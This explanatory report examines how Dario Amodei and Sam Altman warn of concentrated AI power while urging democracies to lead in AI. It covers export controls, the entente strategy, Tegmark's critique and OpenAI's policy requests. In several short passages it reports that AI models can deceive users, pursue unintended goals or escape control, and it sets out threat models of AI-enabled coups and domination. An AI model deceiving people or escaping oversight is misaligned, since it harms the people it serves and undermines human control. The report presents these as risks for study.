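# How Dario Amodei and Sam Altman warn of concentrated AI power while urging democracies to lead in AI

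## The two claims and why they seem to conflict

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman are the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Both warn that advanced AI could put too much power in too few hands. But they also want the United States and its allies to stay well ahead of China in AI, a lead that their own companies would largely hold.

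Amodei made both claims in one essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026. He worried that AI would soon be so capable that it "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". In the next part of the essay, he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips among its members and deny them to outsiders. Building it, he wrote, "puts democracies in the strongest position to contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. Altman made the two claims at different times. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, reported his appeal for a US-led coalition that keeps its lead. The Standard's *OpenAIs Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation* reported that he warned against centralising AI in one company or country when he spoke in New Delhi in February 2026.

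A lead is how far one side's best AI is ahead of the other's, usually measured in months. A side with a large enough lead could impose terms that its rivals couldn't refuse, and that would be concentrated power too. So anyone who fears concentrated power seems to have a reason to fear the lead.

### The two men and their companies

Amodei began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, as he recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and then became vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 and explained why in March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He and some colleagues had noticed that fairly simple algorithms got better at all kinds of cognitive tasks when given more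 computation and data. They expected the trend to continue until the models mattered to whole economies and to national security, and they did not think OpenAI's leaders were taking the safety of such systems seriously. They founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that is also legally committed to a public purpose.

Altman co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which is also a public benefit corporation. He shares Amodei's fear of concentration but sees a different cause. In an August 2026 podcast interview, he worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI, and that those most frightened of the technology might help bring this about by trading "a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei,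 who had asked for government power to block dangerous models. Wheatley's account makes Altman sound opposed to regulation in general, which doesn't fit well with the New Delhi speech, where he said the world needed it "urgently".

The two companies also compete for customers and capital. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) that the company's first public sale of shares and a private placement together raised about $119.5 billion and valued it at about $1.5 trillion. By then, OpenAI had cut the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse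 race*, described OpenAI as stuck in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last one). Both men therefore have a financial interest in the question of who should lead in AI.

### What the contest with China is about

Countries compete over AI, as companies do, and most of the policy arguments about competition between countries concern compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the very large collection of numbers that determines how it responds. Running the trained model for customers takes more chips.

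Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that efficiency gains do not make chips less important. The cost of reaching any level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, he said, but companies were increasing their spending about tenfold a year because a smarter model is worth more. At every point on that falling cost curve, whoever has more chips can train the better model. He saw DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had alarmed Washington that winter, as one more point on the curve. But it worried him because until then every company at the frontier, perhaps three to five of them, had been American.

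Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. The United States can use them against China because American companies develop the most capable chips, and companies in allied countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan make up much of the rest of the supply chain. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% as much in 2027.

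A company short of chips can still catch up by distillation, which means sending a stronger model a huge number of questions and training its own model to answer in the same way. The company gets some of the stronger model's ability without paying for all the research. Anthropic, whose own models are worth copying, says Chinese companies are close behind because of their talent, loopholes in the export controls, and large-scale distillation, which it calls an attack.

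Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. With a closed model, customers send their requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse a request or cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control permanently, since people keep their copies and can strip out the safeguards. Wheatley noted that virtually all the major Chinese AI companies release models this way. OpenAI released two in 2025 but keeps its most powerful models closed, and Anthropic had released none by August 2026. People who worry about the power of companies tend to like open-weight models because no one is in charge of them, and people who worry about misuse tend to dislike them for the same reason.

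The size of American companies' lead over Chinese ones is disputed. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were "at least several months" ahead, but called such estimates uncertain. Three months later Wheatley wrote that Chinese companies had matched the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if Anthropic's estimate was right, one good Chinese release could shrink the lead.

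### Three levels of concentration

In this report, concentration of power means control over others held by so few people that nobody can check or remove them. AI could give a state this control over other states, a government over its citizens, or a company over both governments and citizens.

Between states, the worry is that one country could use AI to conquer others or make them surrender without a fight. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that if one country's military owned all the powerful AI, it would outsmart other countries at every turn, as humans would outsmart mice in a war. He was not sure that nuclear weapons would still deter such a country. Its AI might find ways to track submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches, and a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response.

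Inside a country, the worry is that rulers will stop needing people to carry out their orders. Every dictatorship so far has depended on soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom refuse, whereas armed drones would not. An AI that could read people's messages could also list everyone who disagrees with the government, including those who had never said so openly. Established democracies could be targets too, according to Forethought's research report *AI-Enabled Coups*, which names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to seize power with AI.

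Amodei listed AI companies among the actors he feared, though he admitted that it was awkward for him to say so. He put them fourth, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies have the models and know better than anyone how to use them. They also run large data centres, and some talk to tens or hundreds of millions of people a day. He wrote that companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state but could still use their products to manipulate their users. In June he added two historical comparisons, the American Gilded Age and Britain's East India Company, in which businesses captured a state or began to act like one.

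A balance of power between states does not necessarily protect the people within them. Amodei described a world in which several great powers each have powerful AI and none can overcome the others, but each government can repress its own people, who have no such AI to defend themselves with.

A single policy can also make power less concentrated at one level and more concentrated at another. Suppose that four companies can train frontier models, three American and one Chinese, and that a ban on chip sales stops the Chinese company from training them. The Chinese government now has weaker AI for watching and policing its citizens, so it has less control over them than it would have had. But anyone who wants a frontier model must now buy it from one of three companies instead of four, so power is more concentrated among companies. Between states the result is mixed, because China is less able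 to dominate other countries and the United States is more able to. A supporter and an opponent of the ban can agree on all these effects and still disagree about the ban, because they fear different things most.

### The shared argument in steps

Amodei and Altman have each made the case for a lead several times and in different words. Its core, which also underlies the "entente strategy", Amodei's 2024 proposal that a coalition of democracies gain a clear and perhaps temporary advantage, comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

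1. Powerful AI is coming soon.
2. Whoever leads in powerful AI gains great power over everyone else.
3. An authoritarian leader would be worse than a democratic one.
4. Voters, courts and legislatures can hold a democratic leader in check.
5. So democracies should lead.

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that is better than top human experts in most fields and runs in millions of copies, which he often calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In June 2026 he thought it likely to arrive if existing trends lasted another year or two. Altman made a similar forecast in New Delhi. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that early versions of true superintelligence might be a couple of years away. Neither was certain. In March 2025, when Amodei was speaking of two to four years, he put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent. A later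 date would make the case less urgent but would not refute the rest of it.

The claim about power rests on what so many copies of an AI could do. Amodei imagines a virtual population of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone production, weapons research and other tasks. He wrote that a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Estimates of the present gap are all much shorter than three years, but recursive self-improvement could widen it from months to years. AI would do a growing share of the work of building its successors, so the leading side would pull further ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage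 in models becomes military domination, and why the argument leaves out manufacturing, energy and alliances. He also asks why, if AI does become powerful enough to override those factors, we should assume that the United States will still control it.

Both men can support their warnings about authoritarian rule with existing examples. Anthropic cites the facial recognition and mass collection of biometric data in Xinjiang, the region where China represses the Uyghurs, and expects frontier AI to make such systems cheaper and more pervasive. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this shows how a government treats its own people, while the question for other countries is whether it is aggressive abroad. The distinction is fair, because repression in Xinjiang supports the fear of a government with too much power over its citizens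 but not the fear of one state ruling the others.

The premise about checks matters most, because it is what distinguishes a democratic lead from the concentrated power both men warn against. Anthropic says on its policy page that governments that answer to their people face checks on how they use powerful technology. But Amodei has given reasons to doubt this. He wrote that AI tools need so few people to operate them that a democratic government could get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and spies on its own population, and that those safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He compared democracies to an immune system, which is needed to fight autocracies but can attack the body it protects. The premise also doesn't cover companies. In the United States, private companies hold the most capable models, and voters can't remove the head of Anthropic or OpenAI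 the way they can remove a president.

Critics argue that the warnings and the call for democracies to lead both serve the people who make them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is "currently winning that AI race". Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, writes that AI companies talk of respecting democracy while deploying dangerous technology without the people's consent. In their view, the proposed remedy for concentrated power would leave more of it with the executives who say they fear it.

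Defenders answer that others will build powerful AI anyway, so a careful company's restraint "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", as Amodei (2026) put it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. They also want limits on whoever leads, including AI companies. Amodei describes these limits as "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone".

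## Amodei's 2024 proposal for a temporary lead by democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described the good that powerful AI could do within five to ten years of its arrival. The essay is mostly hopeful and mostly about disease, poverty and work, but Amodei was less sure about peace and democracy. Unlike in the fight against disease, both sides in a human conflict can use AI, and he thought it was likely to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, which would help autocrats. He also noted that American policymakers had once expected trade to make China more liberal, and that it hadn't. He therefore thought democracies would have to work to gain the upper hand by the time powerful AI exists.

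Amodei wanted democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, both to keep authoritarian states from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states. The second aim goes much further than self-defence, because a country can defend itself without changing how its rival governs.

### The steps of the entente strategy

Amodei described the plan in one paragraph and called it his "current guess" at the best approach. The coalition first builds a lead by securing its supply chain, from chipmaking machines to finished chips, and by having its companies train bigger models on more compute as fast as they can. It also blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Delaying a rival by six months adds as much to the lead as moving six months faster, and it is probably safer, because a coalition that can slow its rivals has less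 need to rush its own safety work.

Next, the coalition uses its AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition offers to a wider and wider group of countries if they support its strategy of promoting democracy. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries lose their partners, until they are better off taking the same bargain and agreeing to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits" and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

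It isn't obvious how the coalition would deliver the benefits it promises. It could share a new medicine without sharing the model that designed it, but a country that received the model, or the chips to train one, could also use them for weapons research. The coalition would therefore mostly have to share results, and the countries that joined would depend on it for more. That dependence would give them a reason to cooperate, but it would also give one group of states power over the rest.

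A coalition of democracies would also have to decide which countries to admit. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a strategy of keeping the most advanced AI within a small club of American allies. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were certain members, and Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea were probable ones because of their roles in the supply chain. The club left out Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and India. Because India is the world's largest democracy, a club of American allies would differ from a coalition of democracies.

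Amodei's own version was less strict. In his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he supported the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for buying chips, with China and Russia in the restricted tier. He said countries in the middle tier could still have very large numbers of American chips if the companies hosting them guaranteed that neither the chips nor the work done on them would go to China.

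The name "entente" came from RAND, a nonprofit that researches security policy. Amodei wrote in a footnote that it was the title of a forthcoming RAND paper describing roughly the same strategy as his. The word is French for an understanding between states, and historians use it for the alignment of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War.

Not all RAND researchers favour such a strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster during the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They state that their plan is not meant to win the race or to slow it.

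Another RAND report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, examines a scenario closer to Amodei's plan. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature, interviewed 26 experts and wrote eight scenarios, which they stress are not predictions. In one, a coalition of democracies led by the United States and its allies restricts chips, adopts AI quickly and pulls away from China and Russia. This would require the allies that share the chip supply chain to stay united. It would also require the technology to be controllable, which the researchers call a significant assumption. Finally, leading would have to bring an advantage, which they consider unclear because a country following closely behind might get most of the same benefits.

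### "Eternal 1991"

Amodei wrote that if everything worked, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and around then the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy had won for good. Amodei said in the same essay that this final victory hasn't happened, so he gave two reasons why democracy would last this time.

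Amodei suggested that democracies may be able to turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage over other states. They could also use better AI to counter autocrats' propaganda inside those states and supply information and AI services that autocrats cannot block. He imagined everyone carrying an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević and has written about how to break people's fear of a dictator. Repressive governments survive partly because people who hate them don't know how many others do too, and uncensored AI could let them find out.

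Amodei called these ideas vague and perhaps unrealistically utopian, but they affect how a rival would read the plan. The Chinese Communist Party would see a coalition that wants military superiority over it, control of the chips it needs, and a way to reach its citizens that it cannot block. Amodei presents the bargain as one adversaries would eventually be better off accepting. But the rulers who decide whether to accept it might lose power even if their country would be better off.

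Pavel and colleagues' scenario "The New '90s" resembles Amodei's hope in both name and outcome. In it, other countries trail the United States by more than a year, and the American economy and military pull ahead. But AI is much better at attack than at defence, so the American government takes direct control of developing it and decides who gets access. Amodei pictured a coalition whose benefits spread ever more widely, but this scenario shows how the same lead could end up in the hands of one government, especially if the technology proves too dangerous to share.

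Amodei's plan had few safeguards against that. He wrote that it would need close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments, and "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick". He did not propose a court, a treaty or a vote among members that could overrule an unwise decision. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, later called his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", and pointed to the military record of the United States, which would lead the coalition. Amodei could reply that a flawed democracy is easier to correct than a dictatorship, but that would depend on checks inside the United States, and people in other countries can't vote in its elections.

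### One side or two

Three months later, DeepSeek released the model that alarmed Washington, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that export controls mattered more than before, though some people had concluded that they had failed. He described two possible worlds to make his case.

Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He was certain American companies would have the chips. If China also got them, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI on both sides; otherwise it would be unipolar, at least for a while, with such models only in the United States and allied countries. He thought well-enforced export controls were the only thing that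 could keep the chips from China, which made them the most important factor in determining which world emerged.

Amodei did not think DeepSeek's chips refuted the case for export controls. Press reports said the company had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion. He thought some were probably smuggled and others bought legally before the rules tightened. He argued that a company can hide $1 billion of trade but can hardly hide $10 billion or $100 billion, and that a million chips are physically hard to smuggle.

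Although Amodei fears concentrated power, he did not prefer a bipolar world in which each side limits the other, because he did not think the balance would hold. Even with equal AI, he wrote, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. With its large industrial base, that could give it a commanding lead in "everything". If he is right, parity would not be stable, and democracies need a lead in AI just to avoid falling behind.

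Much of the argument depends on that step, and he supported it with a few sentences about Chinese industry and focus. Pavel and colleagues also wrote a scenario, "Cold War 2", in which the two countries stay at rough parity. The United States has lost its clear edge, and there are drones, cyberattacks and a possible war over Taiwan, but neither country rules the other. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* accepted that an American AI dystopia would be preferable to a Chinese one, but denied that these were the only options.

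In a footnote, Amodei wrote that the goal was to keep authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life. Anthropic repeated this a few weeks later in its February 2025 statement on the AI Action Summit in Paris. The company wrote that democracies must lead and that authoritarian countries must not use AI to establish "global military dominance". It asked for more attention to the supply chain of chips, chipmaking equipment and cybersecurity, and called the summit a missed opportunity.

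By February, Amodei's wording had become more defensive. He wrote of keeping authoritarian countries from dominance, rather than of the coalition achieving military superiority, as he had in October. His policies were much the same, though, and in his January essay he still looked forward to a "commanding and long-lasting lead" for the United States and its allies. A coalition could in principle stop China from dominating others without dominating China, but Amodei had already explained why he thought a tie wouldn't last.

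### What keeps a temporary lead temporary

In the 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that the coalition should seek a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". This means that even a short lead would be worth having, not that the coalition would one day give it up. He hoped the lead would then become durable. In January he suggested that recursive self-improvement might allow a temporary lead to be "parlayed into a durable advantage".

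Suppose that the leader is six months ahead, and that AI of a certain ability doubles the speed of AI research. The leader works at double speed for six months before the follower reaches that ability, and by then it is ahead by a year of progress at the old speed. The follower's research then doubles in speed too, so it needs six months to get to where the leader was at that point. The speedup alone therefore doubles the gap in ability but leaves the follower six months behind, as before.

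For the gap to grow in months as well, something has to keep the follower from repeating what the leader did. A shortage of chips could prevent this, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on and to test their ideas. Or the leader could use its six months of greater ability to sabotage or threaten the follower. A lasting lead would then result from a policy of continuing to hold others back, which voters or allies could in principle change.

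Amodei had also written, in a footnote to the 2024 essay, that AI would probably build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine. AI would keep getting smarter quickly, but experiments, institutions and the physical world would then limit what it could do. This doesn't directly contradict the January essay, since the footnote is about the speed of progress outside AI. But that includes progress in armies and economies, so if factories and human organisations are the bottleneck, a follower has time to catch up before the leader's better models change the balance of power.

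The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, also wrote that the American lead in compute was likely to reinforce itself and become ever harder to close, if technical trends held and export controls remained effective. Copying can narrow the gap. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), treats the race as a contest between firms that protect frontier capabilities and rivals that try to replicate them more cheaply. Distillation is one way to copy a model, but a company still needs chips to run the copy.

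China can also eventually make its own chips. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei put Nvidia about four years ahead of Huawei and expected that gap to close over ten or twenty years. He conceded that the controls might even help China catch up faster. But he thought the next ten years were critical, and that whoever dominated AI would have "military and economic dominance everywhere". On these estimates, the hardware lead is temporary but lasts long enough to decide who dominates AI.

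All of these limits come from outside the coalition. Neither essay sets a date or condition on which the coalition must end its lead, or specifies who would judge that the danger had passed. People who trust the coalition may not mind, but those worried about concentrated power would find it hard to call the lead temporary if it ends only when a rival catches up.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose research group works on AI safety, replied to Amodei's first essay within a month in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He argued that the entente strategy was against American interests, whatever one thinks of China. He denied that anyone could win, whereas other critics ask whether the United States deserves to.

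Tegmark's argument starts from the claim that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Developers might control a system much smarter than themselves by, for instance, proving mathematically how it will behave. Or they might give it goals that suit humanity and that it will keep as it improves itself. Tegmark thought they were far from doing either. Most work called alignment, he wrote, trains language models not to say bad things rather than not to want bad things. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that a company claiming to have a secret plan would be lying, because a company with a real one would publish it so that its competitors could control their AI if they won the race.

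If nobody can control AGI, the race to build it is what Tegmark called a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either crosses the finish line, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He thought Amodei's plan would make the race worse, because a Western attempt to scale quickly "virtually guarantees" that China will do the same and that both will cut corners on safety. He foresaw an "eternal 1984", with a machine as Big Brother, rather than an eternal 1991.

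Other strategists also worry about provoking a rival. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a doctrine under which rivals would preventively sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses that idea for RAND. If rivals would respond this way, an open plan to gain military superiority through AI could provoke an attack before the lead was large enough to deter one.

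Tegmark proposed building "tool AI" instead, which he defined as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. He wanted countries to allow every such tool that met a national safety standard, as they do with drugs and aircraft. The most dangerous products have numerical standards. Regulators accept a jet engine if its chance of failing is below 0.0001 percent per hour, and a reactor if its chance of a meltdown is below 0.0001 percent per year. AGI would have to meet a similar limit before anyone could deploy it, and the rules would also cover development because AGI might escape control at that stage. China and the United States would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, then align them and press other countries to follow.

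Amodei would accept part of Tegmark's diagnosis. Anthropic's Paris statement warned that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals "if not trained very carefully", and it listed loss of control among the dangers that governments should address. The two men disagree over whether careful training can succeed in time. Tegmark judged this highly unlikely based on his knowledge of the field, but other informed people don't share his opinion. In a later post, he described a camp within AI safety that wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it believes superintelligence is coming anyway.

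Tegmark's alternative, "tool AI," also has a weak point, which readers quickly noticed. His definition requires only that people can control the system, so a controllable agent that works alone for days would count, even though most people take the term to mean something like a hammer, which does nothing until someone picks it up. One reader replied that the proposal then amounts to "build AI safely" without saying how. Another asked where OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, would fit. Nobody could give a numerical safety guarantee for o1, but banning it would have meant giving up much of the technology. Tegmark answered that companies should have to prove their products safe, as drug makers do. That would make companies responsible for the proof, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce one for a general-purpose model.

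### Whether China would hold back

The commenters challenged Tegmark most on China. One asked what evidence would make him favour an entente, and whether the United States should still hold back if China's leaders were clearly rushing towards AGI and refusing every agreement. Tegmark replied that each country could restrain itself without an agreement. He argued that a government that lets a company build something uncontrollable loses power along with everyone else, so the American and Chinese governments each have a selfish reason to forbid it at home. He said they hadn't done so because they had not yet understood the stakes.

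Another commenter pointed out that leaders choose between risks. A president who thinks AGI might escape control, but also thinks China is about to build it, may prefer to risk building it first. Either government could also impose strict standards on consumer products while its military pursued AGI in secret. Tegmark's plan would work if each side could verify what the other was doing, but that requires international cooperation, which he hoped would not be needed at first. It would also work if everyone knew that AGI was almost certainly uncontrollable, but that is disputed.

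Whether the United States should race to build AGI depends partly on how bad Chinese dominance would be compared with disaster, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose China will build AGI whatever the United States does. If the United States stays out, there is a 50 percent chance that China loses control of AGI, causing disaster, and a 50 percent chance of Chinese dominance. If the United States races, haste might raise the chance of disaster to 60 percent, and each country might have a 20 percent chance of dominance. Racing would then add 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster and take 30 from the chance of Chinese dominance. An American leader who sees no harm in American dominance would race if Chinese dominance seemed more than a third as bad as disaster. Someone who fears concentrated power anywhere would also count some harm from American dominance, and so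 would need a stronger reason to race.

The calculation changes if China would stop when the United States stops, because staying out then avoids every bad outcome in the example. It also changes as the chance of disaster approaches certainty, because there is then nothing to gain. Tegmark's conclusion follows if one accepts his view of control. If one thinks the danger is lower, his conclusion depends on what China would do.

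Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he supported talks with China but was "not especially optimistic". He said democracies could pass laws to restrain their own companies, but two rivals racing for so much economic and military value were unlikely to slow down much. He thought a narrow agreement on AI systems that act against human interests was possible, and that strong evidence of imminent danger might allow a broader one. Pavel and colleagues imagined such a case in "The Corked Bottle", where an AI accident leads China and the United States to sign a treaty with inspections of data centres. Both continue to develop AGI in secret, though more slowly.

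Enforcing a ban could also concentrate power. One commenter expected better algorithms and cheaper chips to bring dangerous AI within reach of small data centres in the following decade, and then of home computers. To enforce a ban, governments would have to monitor ever smaller machines, block encrypted traffic and eventually confiscate personal computers. He didn't believe they would go that far. If they did, they would be carrying out much of the surveillance that warnings about authoritarian AI describe.

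### Loss of control or lasting authoritarian rule

Another disagreement is about which disaster to fear more. A commenter under *The Hopium Wars* thought this was the central one. He put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that Amodei saw a 50 to 75 percent chance of permanent authoritarian rule if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone who held those beliefs would accept considerable technical risk to keep autocrats from getting powerful AI first.

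Another reader observed that the two dangers are linked, because people can use AI to rule forever only if they can control it. The chance of permanent authoritarian rule is therefore the chance that humans keep control, multiplied by the chance that such rule follows if they do. Two people might both put that second chance at 60 percent. If the first thinks humans have only a 20 percent chance of keeping control, the risk of permanent authoritarian rule is 12 percent and the risk of losing control is 80 percent. If the second puts the chance of keeping control at 90 percent, those risks are 54 and 10 percent. Although they agree about the political risk, the first would support Tegmark and the second would support the entente.

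Tegmark answered that even someone who thinks authoritarian rule far more likely than extinction would be "crazy" to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it, and that China would be too. He argued that the United States and China could keep improving controllable tools while nuclear weapons deterred each from trying to conquer the other. Amodei later raised doubts about nuclear deterrence. If controllable AI can undermine it, a country could threaten its rivals with the kind of tools Tegmark would allow, and countries would still compete for a lead even if none built AGI.

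## Altman's call for American leadership and his warning about one company or one country

Altman made his case for a democratic lead in AI in *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024, three months before Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that either the United States and allied nations would build a global AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian states and movements would use AI to "cement and expand their power". He saw "no third option". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he told a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 that centralising AI in "one company or country could lead to ruin", and made no exception for the United States.

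The choice Altman offered in 2024 combines the question of which country builds the best AI with the question of how widely its builders share it. An American government could lead in AI and use it to entrench itself, or companies in an authoritarian country could give their models away, as most big Chinese AI companies now do. The Chinese releases don't fit Altman's prediction that authoritarian regimes would "keep a close hold" on the benefits of AI, though he could answer that companies that are behind give models away to win users, and that Beijing may stop them once they lead.

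### Four measures and who would gain from them

Altman wanted a US-led coalition of like-minded countries, and he listed four things that American government and industry had to get right.

On security, American companies would strengthen their cyber defences and data centres to stop hackers from stealing training data or model weights (a model's trained parameters). The government would help develop the defences. AI companies would benefit most directly, because a thief who copies the weights gets the product of an enormous investment for almost nothing. The public would also benefit, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards.

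Altman wrote of his second measure that "infrastructure is destiny". He wanted policymakers to work with companies to build many more data centres and power plants, and to train more researchers and engineers. He expected this to create jobs across the country and make AI available to more people. OpenAI would profit because it needs the compute, as would builders, power companies and chip designers.

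The third measure, commercial diplomacy, meant setting clear rules for export controls, foreign investment, and which chips, data and code could be kept in data centres abroad. Countries that joined the coalition would get American technology, and American companies would gain customers there. Altman also wanted developers in those countries to have open-source models. Countries outside the coalition would have to buy their technology elsewhere or build it themselves.

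Finally, Altman wanted new international norms, with a role for poorer countries and a continuing dialogue with China. He had earlier suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He now added a second model, a network of national AI safety institutes with an investment fund, which countries could use to expand their computing capacity if they followed "democratic AI protocols". His third model was ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses. The US government set it up in 1998, and it is now an independent nonprofit. Poorer countries would have the most to gain from the fund, although much of the money would probably go to American chip designers.

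Critics noticed that much of this would help OpenAI. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, replied the same day in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024). It agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls but said he had not addressed the full problem. The group's harsher *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* described the agenda as a request for government money without any concrete safety proposals. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* noted an undertone suggesting that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

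The complaint about safety is largely right. Altman proposed institutions that might one day set standards, but no rule that an American company would have to follow before releasing a model. The complaint about money is weaker, because a policy can enrich OpenAI and still be good for the country. But OpenAI's financial interest makes Altman's support poor evidence that the policy is good for the country.

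### What OpenAI asked of the White House in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI turned the argument into detailed requests, which Lehane (2025), its head of global affairs, sent to the White House science office as it prepared an AI Action Plan for President Trump. He opened by quoting one of Trump's executive orders on sustaining "America's global dominance" in AI, and wrote that American-led AI must prevail over AI led by the Chinese Communist Party.

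Lehane gave three principles for democratic AI. The first was a free market with fair competition. The second was freedom for developers and users to direct their tools, within common-sense safety standards. The third was that governments must not use AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states. So OpenAI was already warning about concentrated power in the same document in which it endorsed American dominance. But the third principle applies only to governments, so a company could amass power without breaking it.

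Lehane's first request was protection from state laws. He counted 781 AI-related bills in American states that year, and argued that such laws burden American companies more than Chinese ones because states can enforce them more easily against domestic companies. He proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share information about risks and capabilities with the federal government, and the government would give them liability protection and override state rules on the security of frontier models. He cited SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, as an example of such a rule. Fortune (2025) remarked that Altman had "begged for AI regulation many times" and that his company now wanted protection from it.

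A single national rule is defensible, because fifty different laws could cost a small company more than a large one, and Congress is as democratic as a state legislature. But Lehane asked for a voluntary scheme to replace binding state laws. Voters, courts and legislatures are supposed to make a democratic lead safer than an authoritarian one, and OpenAI wanted to reduce the role of state legislatures.

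On exports, Lehane borrowed two terms from sales planning. The "total addressable market" for American AI was the whole world except China and its few allies, and the "serviceable addressable market" was the countries that would rather build on democratic systems. He proposed to keep the three tiers of the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which Amodei also supported, but to put many more countries in the top one:

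- The top tier would include countries that committed to democratic AI principles and posed little risk of passing chips on. They would face no national caps on compute.
- The middle tier would hold only countries that had failed to stop chips or other American technology from reaching China or its allies. They could move up by improving their controls.
- China and the countries aligned with it would have no access to democratic AI systems at all.

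Much of the plan is about sales. Lehane wanted American diplomacy to "maximally expand" the market share of democratic AI in the top tier and coordinate global bans on Huawei's chips. This is in tension with his principle of free competition, though he could argue that a company answering to the Chinese state is not an ordinary competitor. OpenAI later pursued the sales plan abroad through its OpenAI for Countries programme.

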